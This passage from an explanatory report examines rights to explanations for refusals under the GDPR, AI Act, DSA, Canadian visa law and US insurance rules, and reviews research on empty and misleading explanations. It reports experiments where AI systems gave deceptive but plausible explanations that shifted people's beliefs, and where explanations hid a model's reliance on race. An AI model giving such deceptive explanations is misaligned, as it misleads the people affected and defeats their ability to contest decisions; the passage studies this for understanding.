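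CK can therefore check the facts about herself, and is entitled to a true account of the rule and how it led to her refusal. But the ruling does not clearly entitle her to the evidence she would need to test that account, such as the 25 other assessments. A company breaks the law if it sends a plausible but false explanation, but the person who receives it may never learn that it is false.

CK had an unusual advantage, because a very good score obviously did not fit with a refusal. Most people a lender refuses will have a poor score and an explanation that seems to match it. They would have to persuade a data protection authority to investigate, which can demand all the information it needs from the company, including information that the person cannot get.

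A future court might still decide that people must be able to verify an explanation. The judges wrote that the explanation has to let people exercise their rights "effectively", and it is hard to contest a decision effectively using a false account. The CJEU only interprets the law, so CK's case had to go back to Vienna more than five years after she first won, and the court there could order more than the minimum that the CJEU described.

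### What happens when a company claims a trade secret

There are good reasons to keep some of a scoring method secret. Building a model costs money, and a competitor with the formula could copy it for free. Applicants who knew the formula might also misreport facts to raise their scores. Some of the evidence also concerns other people, and each of the 25 assessments would have shown CK a stranger's personal details.

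Austrian law generally resolved this conflict in the company's favour, by denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a country cannot fix the result in advance when the interests have to be weighed case by case. Instead, the dispute goes through these steps:

1. The company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data.
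2. It hands the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court.
3. The authority or court weighs the person's interest in the information against the interest in secrecy.
4. It decides how much of the material the person may see.

A company can no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by calling its method confidential. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the trade, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A formula may well qualify, but the fact that a lender considers debt and income probably does not, since every lender considers them.

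Richard de la Tour thought that real conflicts would be uncommon, because a company does not owe anyone its algorithm. This is a good reply to most of the case for secrecy. If Dun & Bradstreet told CK which facts about her had lowered her assessment, a competitor could do very little with that information. The worry that applicants will report false information is stronger, but it depends on the factor. An applicant who learns that her debts are too high and pays them off becomes a better risk. If she learns that a certain job title helps, she might falsely claim it, but a lender can check job titles.

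The Vienna court pointed out that the procedure disadvantages the person. If only an authority sees the material, she cannot test the explanation herself and has to trust the authority's conclusion. The authority's experts may understand the formula much better than she does, but they don't know her circumstances and might not notice that the model had used an address she left three years ago.

EU trade-secret law contains a possible compromise. In lawsuits over stolen secrets, a court can restrict confidential documents to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The Vienna court had raised this law in its questions, but the CJEU did not say whether an authority should use the same arrangement for explanations.

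On 11 March, twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority responded by writing to the trade association for financial services to point out the duty to explain credit scores (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only decisions that software makes alone or, since the SCHUFA ruling, effectively determines, which leaves a large gap. If a recruiter reads a software ranking, thinks about it and then rejects an applicant, the employer may owe the applicant no explanation under Article 15(1)(h).

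A person can demand an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act if an organisation based a decision about her on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, and the decision has legal effects or affects her about as seriously. She must also consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must fall within one of the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. Annex III also covers critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, but Article 86 excludes those systems.

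She can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, the deployer, not the developer, has to answer her. The developer must give the deployer the necessary information in the system's instructions.

The article does not apply where EU law already provides the same right, so the GDPR will still govern most fully automated refusals. It also covers only AI systems, and the Act's definition excludes software that just follows rules written by people. A fixed 40% debt limit would therefore fall outside the article, though the GDPR covers a refusal that software makes under such a limit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado for a similar exemption.

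Article 86 also leaves unclear how much detail "the main elements of the decision" requires. An employer might write, "Software ranked 300 applications and placed yours 212th. Our recruiter interviewed the top 20." This explains the role of the software and, arguably, the main elements of the decision, but it does not tell the applicant why she came 212th. The CJEU might read Article 86 as generously as it read Article 15, since "meaningful" appears in both, but an employer could point out that Article 86 does not mention the logic of the system.

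### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Under Article 113 of the original *EU AI Act*, most of the Act, including Article 86, was to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. It cites delays in the technical standards that companies needed and in setting up the national bodies that would oversee and assess the systems.

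The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The new date for the areas in Annex III is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. The general date of 2 August 2026 did not change, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026).

A rejected job applicant could argue that Article 86 already applies. The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, Annex III already lists employment, and an employer can explain a decision without a technical standard.

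The employer has a better argument. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6 classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. The Omnibus postponed section 1 of Chapter III, which includes Article 6. Article 6 also exempts systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, so without it there is no way to tell which of those systems are high-risk. On this reading, Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026 but will have no high-risk systems to cover until 2 December 2027. That seems the more likely outcome, although a court could decide otherwise.

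Even if the applicant won this argument, she might not get much of an explanation before the later date. Until then, developers do not have to write the instructions that deployers would rely on, and deployers do not have to keep a high-risk system's logs or tell people about its use.

### A separate proposal to change Article 22

The Omnibus on AI did not change the GDPR. The amended AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the clause that leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from some special provisions on data use. But in November 2025 the European Commission also proposed an omnibus on data law, which would reword Article 22 of the GDPR. The Parliament and the Council must approve it before it can become law.

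The proposed wording would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. At present, someone can argue that an automated refusal was not "necessary" for a contract because an employee could have assessed her application. The proposal would rule out this argument by letting a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Companies would then find it easier to automate refusals, and more of the people they refuse would depend on Article 15 to find out why.

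## What forms do vague reasons take, and where have they been recorded?

A deployer that must give a reason can still write one that nobody could disprove. Regulation B bans two such reasons by name, but there are many others. The table below sorts them into eight forms and gives a real example of each, along with a question that would expose it.

Most of the wordings come from two court cases. The Federal Court of Canada (2025) quoted in full a Canadian visa officer's notes on refusing a businessman from Pakistan. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) quoted the social network X's terms and its messages to a Dutch user whose account it had hidden from search. The catch-all category is an option in a European database of platforms' decisions. The appeal to security comes from *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing by Canada's immigration department (IRCC)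 that explains why the department keeps certain keywords secret.

| Form | Real wording | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the outcome | "stated business purpose is insufficiently substantiated" | What was missing? |
| Names a source or system, not a fact | "automated mechanisms to analyse posts" | Which post, and what was wrong with it? |
| Catch-all category | "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" | Which term? |
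| Overall assessment | "Weighing the factors in this application" | Which factors counted against me? |
| Identical text in different cases | "If this request is related to a profile, post, or ad" | What would you have written if my case had been different? |
| List that excludes nothing | "for any reason, including but not limited to" | Which reason does this rule out? |
| Appeal to security | disclosure "could encourage fraud" | Who outside the organisation can see what you withheld? |
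| Changes once challenged | first "insufficiently substantiated", then, in court, no itinerary | Who recorded this reason before the challenge? |

A reason that only restates the outcome is as hard to disprove as "you did not meet our criteria". A catch-all category, such as "you violated our terms", is nearly as hard to disprove, because any rule that a platform enforces is one of its terms. A deployer that cites an overall assessment can concede every fact the person disputes and still reply that other factors outweighed them.

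Identical text is harder to spot because each person sees only her own letter, so someone has to collect several refusals and compare them. If people with very different files received the same sentence, that sentence probably doesn't depend on what was in any of the files. But standard wording can still be testable. The grant program's sentence about its $75,000 limit would be testable even if a thousand people received it.

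A deployer that cites security may have a specific and true reason that it won't disclose. Its concern has some basis, since a fraudster who knew which words attract attention could avoid them. But, as with trade secrets under the GDPR, someone independent has to see the material on behalf of the person affected by the decision.

When a deployer changes its reason after a challenge, each version may be testable. But if the deployer can replace every reason the applicant disproves, nothing she finds will overturn the refusal.

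### "Insufficient income"

A specific reason can also be wrong because the deployer picked a conventional phrase. In July 2026, a bank asked the American Bankers Association how to explain a refused mortgage. The applicant was not a permanent US resident but had a strong credit score, a stable job and a consistent income. The bank doubted that the income would continue and proposed giving "insufficient income" as the reason. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) advised against this because the current income was sufficient and Regulation B requires the actual reason. It suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" instead.

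"Insufficient income" is testable, and the applicant could have found that it was false by comparing her payslips with the bank's requirements. But most people have no reason to doubt such an ordinary explanation. She might have looked for a better-paid job or applied for a smaller loan, but neither would have removed the bank's doubt. With the accurate wording, she could at least see what evidence would be useful, such as a long employment contract.

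Even the suggested wording leaves out immigration status. The bank had asked about applicants who cannot establish legal residency or permission to work, which is presumably why it doubted that their income would last. ABA Banking Journal advised it not to cite immigration status, because that was not itself the reason and because the applicant might suspect unlawful discrimination. An applicant who has worked for the same employer for six years could therefore be told that her income might not be stable, without realizing that the bank was worried about her visa.

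### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

Online platforms make far more decisions than banks, and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to give reasons for many of these. Article 17 applies when a company that hosts users' content removes or hides it, stops payments for it, or suspends an account, because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. The company must send the user a statement of reasons that covers:

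- what it restricted and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long;
- the facts and circumstances it relied on;
- whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision;
- the law or contract term it applied, and why the content breaks it;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform's statement of reasons must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and must allow the user to challenge the decision effectively. GFF, a German civil-liberties group, argues in a complaint against YouTube that this requires a platform to identify which aspect of the content it objects to. But *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the DSA contains no benchmark for "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". In practice, each platform decides how much detail is enough.

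Platforms must also send their statements to a public database run by the European Commission. The database leaves out the content to protect people's privacy, so researchers rely mainly on the category a platform chose to learn what it objected to. Of the 17 categories, 14 describe kinds of harmful or illegal content, such as scams or self-harm, and three are catch-alls, including "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

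*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) estimates that over 99.8% of the statements cite the platform's own terms instead of a law. The ground for a decision and its category are separate fields, so a platform can cite its own terms and still choose "scams" as the category. Ranucci and colleagues at one point wrongly describe the figure as the share of statements that use a catch-all category.

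The other studies that Ranucci and colleagues review are better evidence of vagueness. Trujillo and colleagues found in 2025 that platforms seldom used the optional fields for extra detail. Groesch and colleagues reported in 2026 that nearly half of the platforms they analysed gave no meaningful information beyond the mandatory category. Eßer and Spanakis matched 100 of TikTok's statements to the most relevant clauses of its terms, and found that the statements and clauses were both often catch-alls, so looking up the rule would not have helped those users much.

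Ranucci and colleagues suspect that platforms' vague reasons are partly due to the database itself, not only to platforms doing as little as they can. They had a language model, GPT-4.1, sort passages from 447 policy documents of 31 services into the database's 17 categories. The catch-all for other violations accounted for 1,330 of the 6,225 labels, or 21.4%, more than any other category. A platform might choose the catch-all to avoid legal risk or save work, but those motives can't explain the model's labels.

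That percentage describes the platforms' written rules, so it doesn't measure how often platforms themselves choose the catch-all. The model's labels were also unreliable. When one of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand, only 12% of the model's uses of the catch-all matched hers.

The published list of categories is stronger evidence for their argument. The catch-all category's subcategories include age restrictions and prohibited goods, although other categories already cover the protection of minors and prohibited products. A marketplace that removes an advert for a banned product can therefore truthfully report the removal under either category. It has no guidance on which to choose, and a company that fears enforcement may well choose the broader label.

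Entries in the database are also separate from the messages that users receive. A platform might send a user a full explanation and the database only a category, or it might send the user something even vaguer than that category. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) used a language model to grade 25 real entries, one per platform, and the author checked its coding, but the study did not examine the statements that platforms sent to users. The database format records well who decided, about what material and under which rule, but it does not record why the case was open to doubt.

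### Mekić against X

Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD student, had used X since 2008 and paid for a premium account. In October 2023 he shared a news item about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. Two days later, another user noticed that nobody could find his account. X had stopped suggesting it, removed his posts from search results, and stopped showing them to people who didn't follow him. It had done this without telling him, a practice known as shadow banning.

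Mekić wrote to X to ask why. X later told the court that it had sent him three messages:

1. On 15 October 2023, an automatic reply said that a specialist would review his request and might respond "in select cases".
2. On 14 November, an email explained that X had automated mechanisms to detect posts that may be associated with child sexual exploitation, and that these may restrict a post's reach.
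3. On 12 January 2024, a letter from X's representative identified the post and acknowledged that it had not broken X's rules.

The judge rejected X's argument that these messages satisfied Article 17. The automatic reply contained none of the required information. X could not prove that Mekić had received the November email, which was too general in any case. The January letter left out the extent of the restriction and how he could challenge it. X also cited the enormous number of posts it handles, but the judge replied that the DSA requires more of large platforms.

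He could have done very little to challenge the phrase "automated mechanisms", because he could not show that they had made a mistake about him. Once X named the post, anyone could read it and see that it was about a news report. But X had already lifted the restriction in October 2023, so there was no restriction left to reverse by the time he received a testable reason.

The judge concluded that X had breached Article 17 but would not formally declare the breach or order X to send a proper statement, because Mekić now knew the reason for the restriction and had claimed no harm from the delay. X had to pay him $1.87, the value of his subscription while the restriction lasted. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, called this the first award of damages under the DSA, but the judge awarded the money for breach of contract.

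In the contract claim, the judge also considered the longest reason X gave, a term that allowed it to withdraw paid services "for any reason, including but not limited to" several listed ones. The judge held that the term was unfair under EU consumer law because it let X change or suspend its own obligations without limit, so X could not rely on it against the claimant.

Techdirt, an American technology blog, objected that Article 17 forces websites to explain themselves to trolls and in effect outlaws shadow banning malicious users. Secrecy can be useful, because a spammer who knows that a platform has hidden his account can open another. But it also prevents people from reporting mistakes. X's software hid Mekić's account in reaction to a post about a news report, and he found out only because other users noticed that he had disappeared.

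He obtained more under the GDPR in a separate case, in which a Dutch court ordered X to explain the automated decision to him, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the order covered X's "reputation scores", its labels, and a system named Guano that tracks every monitoring action on an account. X appealed, and in April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal confirmed his right to see the personal data X held on him, NL Times reported.

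### Visa refusals in Canada

Vague reasons from public bodies are easiest to find in Canada, because people refused a visa can challenge the decision in the Federal Court, and its judgments often quote the officer's notes. The court decides whether the refusal was reasonable, and to be reasonable its reasons must be transparent, intelligible and justified.

Imran Ilyas, who manages an educational institution in Pakistan, wanted to visit Canada to research a similar business there. In March 2024 an officer at Canada's immigration department, IRCC, refused him a visitor visa. The officer gave only four sentences of reasoning, stating that they had reviewed the application, that the business purpose was "insufficiently substantiated", that after weighing the factors they were not satisfied that Ilyas would leave Canada on time, and that they had refused the application for these reasons.

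Ilyas had sent financial documents and a letter about how he ran his institution. In August 2025, Justice Thorne set aside the refusal because nobody could tell from the notes why this evidence fell short.

At the hearing, the government's lawyer suggested that the officer may have been dissatisfied because Ilyas had not sent an itinerary or similar documents. Justice Thorne agreed that this might have been a valid reason if the officer had given it, but refused to speculate about the officer's thinking or to accept a reason that someone else supplied 17 months later.

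A sound decision may therefore come with vague reasons. The officer may have read the whole file, noticed the missing itinerary and summarised it badly, or may never have opened the documents. The four sentences are consistent with both possibilities. Ilyas won a new decision by a different officer, not a visa, and that officer could lawfully refuse him again with better reasons.

He also suspected that software had made the decision, because all three entries made in his file that day had the same timestamp, 4:47:48 pm. He blamed Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that IRCC developed to process visas faster. Justice Thorne found no evidence for this, and the record contained an officer's identification number.

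IRCC says Chinook uses no artificial intelligence and neither makes nor recommends decisions. The tool displays the information in an applicant's file more conveniently, and IRCC measured an efficiency gain of 18–30% in a sample study in December 2020. If IRCC's account is right, these refusals are human decisions, not automated ones. But officers also use Chinook to prepare their reasons, so it may have a large effect on what applicants read.

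*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) compares two kinds of argument that applicants have made against the Chinook tool. Arguments against the tool itself failed. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the applicant argued that artificial intelligence had contributed to his refusal, but the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant could not show that Chinook had made the officer overlook anything important.

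Applicants did better when they challenged the reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes consisted largely of standard text that appeared to come from Chinook, and the court set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), the officer had not properly responded to the applicant's fairly detailed explanation of her study plan. The court did not hold in either case that standard text is improper. In a later case about a visitor visa, the Federal Court of Canada noted that standard text can be acceptable if the conclusion follows from the premises and the wording gives no cause to doubt that the officer considered the facts.

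*Mehrara* (2024) exposed a gap in this approach. The applicants wanted the court to see the working notes and risk indicators that Chinook had generated. Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer's reasons did not answer the applicants' evidence, but he held that the court did not need the notes or indicators. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that he considered an officer's thoughts "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to assessing reasons.

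The court thus reviewed whether the stated reason justified the refusal, not whether it was the actual reason. Suppose an officer refuses a student because of a risk indicator but writes a careful paragraph about weaknesses in her study plan. The refusal could well survive review, because the paragraph justifies it even though it doesn't give the officer's real reason. Justice Battista did warn that systematically deleting such material may not be best practice, particularly where there are risk indicators.

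IRCC also withholds some of the keywords that officers enter into Chinook to flag trends or particular concerns. The department says that releasing keywords about investigative techniques and risk profiles could encourage fraud. It also says that any flag on an individual application would appear in the notes on that person's file.

According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals*, IRCC has sent officers' notes with refusals of most temporary visas and permits since 29 July 2025, and with most refusals of permanent residence since 26 May 2026. It may remove parts of the notes it considers private or sensitive. IRCC advises people who go to court to state that they have not received the reasons, even if they have the notes, because the court can then request the complete reasons and check whether anything is missing.

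Two days after the first notes went out, BUILA's *IRCC adds officer decision notes to visa refusals* quoted one critic who found the early examples "disappointingly brief and surface-level". That was too soon to judge the policy, but a note can't be more informative than what the officer wrote, and Ilyas would have learned almost nothing from the note in his case.

None of these sources counts the refusals that rest on vague reasons. *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (2025), by the immigration law firm Warren Creates, draws on court statistics and argues that officers frequently give inadequate or boilerplate reasons. But the firm sees the problem from the applicants' side, and people who go to court are probably not typical of everyone IRCC refuses.

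### Health insurers

American health insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing certain care. In January 2024, a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, adopted a rule that since January 2026 has required the insurers it covers to give a specific reason whenever they deny a request (CMS, 2024). The rule covers private Medicare plans, Medicaid, the children's insurance program CHIP, and plans sold on the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov. It excludes prescription drugs and the insurance that most Americans get through an employer.

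The agency declined to define "specific reason" but gave examples, which Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* quotes. An insurer could write that its records show the patient has already had a similar service. The patient can easily test that, since she will know whether she had it. An insurer could also cite the plan provisions behind the denial. If it cites only a clause excluding care that is not medically necessary, the doctor still doesn't know why the insurer thinks this patient could do without the treatment.

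The rule also requires insurers to publish statistics each year. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from a health-policy research organisation, analysed the first set, from 14 insurers with about 71 million members. These are the figures for standard, non-urgent requests in 2025:

| Type of insurance | Requests denied | Denials overturned, of those appealed |
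|---|---|---|
| Private Medicare plans | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov plans | 18% | 43% |

Patients and doctors rarely appeal, and those who do may have the strongest cases, so the appeals don't show that two-thirds of all the Medicare denials were wrong. KFF adds that some requests may have lacked the right documents. Those denials would have been defensible, but the insurer could have spared the patient an appeal by naming the missing document.

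Insurers also differ widely in how often they reverse denials on appeal. In private Medicare plans, Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials, and Kaiser Permanente 40%. Centene may refuse too readily, or it may receive more incomplete requests. We can't tell which from these figures, because insurers don't have to publish their reasons for denial. KFF's *Insurers' Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026) had already said in April that there was no way to assess whether a denial was appropriate.

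These figures also can't show whether the duty to give a specific reason has worked, because they cover the year before it began. The 2026 figures won't show this either unless CMS asks for the reasons. In April 2026, CMS proposed further requirements in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act Interoperability Standards* (2026). According to KFF, insurers would have to publish the number of requests behind each percentage and report on drugs separately, but KFF mentions no duty to publish reasons.

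CMS's *Send 'Reason for Denial' Value in Prior Authorization Data* (May 2026) instructed the operators of a Medicare database to include the code for why a request was denied when they send the agency's own prior-authorisation records to the system that supplies patients' data. That system had been receiving the records without the code.

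## Do people notice when a reason is empty or false?

If an insurer's denial letter gives an empty or false reason and the patient doesn't notice, she may not appeal a denial that the insurer would have reversed. Researchers have tested how people react to such reasons, but mostly with requests, recommendations and news headlines, so their results apply only indirectly to refusals.

### "Because I have to make copies"

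The best-known experiment took place at a photocopier in the City University of New York. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, describe how an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages. The researchers counted the favour as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if that person had fewer. These are the shares who agreed:

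| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but for a large favour it worked no better than giving no reason. The groups were so small that the gap between 60% and 93% was five people, and the advantage of the real reason for large favours fell just short of statistical significance. One of the two experimenters also knew what the researchers expected to find.

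A blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counted 1,514 citations of the experiment. In a paper by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), experimenters also asked to go first at copying machines. In the first of its four studies, with 82 people, compliance depended on the kind of reason the experimenter gave, which suggests that people were listening.

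Losing a loan or a medical treatment is much more like the large favour than the small one, so the experiment gives some reason to hope that people who are refused something important will read the explanation properly.

### Empty explanations from software

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, adapted the small favour to a mock diet app. Thirty Germans with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

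Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. The median answer was 3 with no explanation, 4 with an empty one and 5 with a real one. Eight of the ten people given empty explanations agreed that they understood how the app processed the data. Six of those given real explanations also agreed, though four of the six agreed strongly.

When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. The empty text may have had an unfair advantage, because it also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result. With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues did not test any of these differences for significance. They took up the researcher Adrian Weller's worry that a deployer might use an empty explanation "as a psychological tool to soothe users".

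A larger experiment measured satisfaction and learning separately. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answers. One group of 63 got nothing more, a second got explanations that added no information, and a third got explanations that reflected how the right answer was calculated. All three groups then did ten more cases without help, for a bonus.

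People given useful explanations made smaller errors in the test than people given empty ones, and earned larger bonuses than both other groups. The type of explanation accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors, a moderate effect. People given empty explanations did no better than people given none, yet they rated their explanations as satisfying as the useful ones, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference between the two.

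Who seems to be giving the reason may also matter. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study by Lee and colleagues on the removal of online content. Empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. In a study by Liu, empty explanations raised trust only if readers thought a human had written them. If these results hold for refusals, an empty reason would be more effective in a letter signed by a loan officer than in an automatic message.

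Empty explanations can also backfire. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with the help of an AI's prediction. Fewer people followed the AI when its prediction came with a bogus explanation than when it came with none. Participants tended to stick with their first choice. Many people have their own opinions about Eurovision songs, whereas a loan applicant has no such intuition about how a lender's software weighs her record.

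### False explanations that fit

An attentive reader can see that "because I have to make copies" is an empty reason, but she can only tell that a specific reason is false if she knows something that contradicts it.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this on law students. They first asked 47 students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend if a judge granted bail. The students most wanted the model to consider previous time in jail and missed court dates, and most objected to race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, relying on race and gender and ignoring the other two. Of the students, 41 saw either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

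| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail time and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| An explanation with jail time and missed court dates only | 88% |

All three explanations matched the model's predictions at least 97% of the time. They could do so without mentioning race because other facts, such as postcode, can stand in for it. The students also knew that the explanations showed only correlations, but the warning did not stop them from being misled. Each group had only about ten people, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be due to chance.

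Six other students could examine the model with an interactive tool, for instance by checking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to prove much, but unlike the other students, they could look for the missing factor.

### What language models add

Lakkaraju and Bastani had to design their misleading explanations with some care, but a language model can now write a fluent justification for almost any claim in seconds. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such justifications on 589 Americans. Each person rated how true 20 news headlines seemed, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then gave its verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and the person could change the rating. About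 half the participants saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw an explanation of a sentence or two.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, a little under half in each case.

Danry and colleagues also report that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison is weaker evidence because they had not planned it in advance, and it may partly reflect how much room people had to change their ratings. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the truth, but three points away from it.

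People who did well on a test of reflective thinking resisted the false explanations no better than others. People who thought they knew a lot about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a false explanation. But they rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel well informed.

Participants did notice some bad logic. When an explanation of a false headline wouldn't have supported the verdict even if it were true, belief was 0.35 points lower than with a logically valid explanation. For true headlines, faulty logic made no significant difference. An applicant might notice bad logic if a lender refused her because she had lived at the same address for nine years, since that is no obvious reason to refuse anyone. But "Your debt is too high for your income" would seem logical even if the software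 had rejected her for her postcode.

GPT-3, which wrote the explanations, is very old, and newer models write more convincingly, but the researchers showed participants only its best explanations, which they had checked by hand. An earlier version, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, reports 1,192 participants because it includes people who rated trivia. The researchers got at least one trivia answer wrong. They treated "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labelled an explanation that the box is orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines don't depend on the trivia.

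In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people saw either a correct answer with a valid explanation or a wrong answer justified in the same style, and reported nearly the same trust in both. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) identifies a problem with experiments of this kind. If the AI is nearly always right, people who believe everything it tells them will nearly always be right too, and the experiment won't reveal that they can't recognise a mistake. The same could happen at a lender whose refusals are mostly sound. Applicants who accept every explanation would usually be right to, and the few the lender had refused by mistake would look just like the rest.

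### Why a satisfied reader is a problem

Much of the law on automated decisions relies on people to start a review when they are refused. Huang and Grote discuss the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's argument that people have a right to an explanation because they need one to stand up for their own interests. But someone who is satisfied by an empty reason sees no need to act.

Her silence also misleads the deployer. The deployer may receive few complaints because its software makes few mistakes, or because its letters are soothing. The Social Security experiment suggests that if the deployer chooses between two letters by asking customers which one satisfies them more, an empty letter could do as well as a useful one. A deployer could therefore end up giving empty reasons without intending to deceive anyone.

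If she does appeal, the human who reviews her case can be misled too. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions. Those who had help from a biased AI and saw a visual explanation of its bias decided more fairly than those who had the AI without the explanation or no AI at all. But the explanation did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's recommendation.

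### People with something at stake

None of the participants in these experiments had been refused anything. The people at the photocopier risked a short wait, and most of the others risked at most a small bonus. Someone who needs an operation will probably read her insurer's letter more carefully than a paid volunteer reads a headline.

She also knows her own history, so she may notice a reason that is false about her. But if the letter is wrong about what the software did, she is in the same position as the law students who saw an explanation that didn't mention race.

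*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) comes closer to a real refusal. Participants read about Cora, aged 57, whose bank had rejected her loan application. They compared a reply saying that the bank would still have rejected her if she had asked for a much smaller loan with one that added "because your Age is 57". People preferred replies that included the reason, and this one would give Cora something to dispute, possibly as age discrimination. But this preference doesn't show that they would have noticed a false reason. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations of denied requests, but its readers were language models.

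Trust is also an imperfect guide to what people do. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), which also used language models as readers, cites a 2026 study by Spillner and colleagues in which people's stated trust in a system did not match how much they relied on it. An applicant might believe a lender's explanation and appeal anyway because an appeal is free. Another might find the explanation absurd but apply elsewhere rather than appeal, because she needs the money this week.

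A deployer could measure the effect on appeals directly by sending some people its usual notice and others a more specific one, chosen at random. It would also have to recheck a sample of the refusals to find out which were wrong, because the number of appeals alone could be misleading. Suppose that a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and that the two notices lead to these appeals (the figures are invented):

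| | Vague notice | Testable notice |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals by the 100 people wrongly refused | 10 | 40 |
| Appeals by the 900 people rightly refused | 90 | 45 |
| All appeals | 100 | 85 |

With the testable notice, more of the wrongly refused people find the mistake, while some of the correctly refused people check the reason, see that it is correct and don't appeal. Total appeals fall by 15%, but four times as many wrongly refused people challenge the decision. A lender that counted only the total might think its customers were happier.

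## Can a true reason still leave a person unable to change the outcome?

When several rules each disqualify someone, a letter that names only one can lead her to fix that problem and then be refused again.

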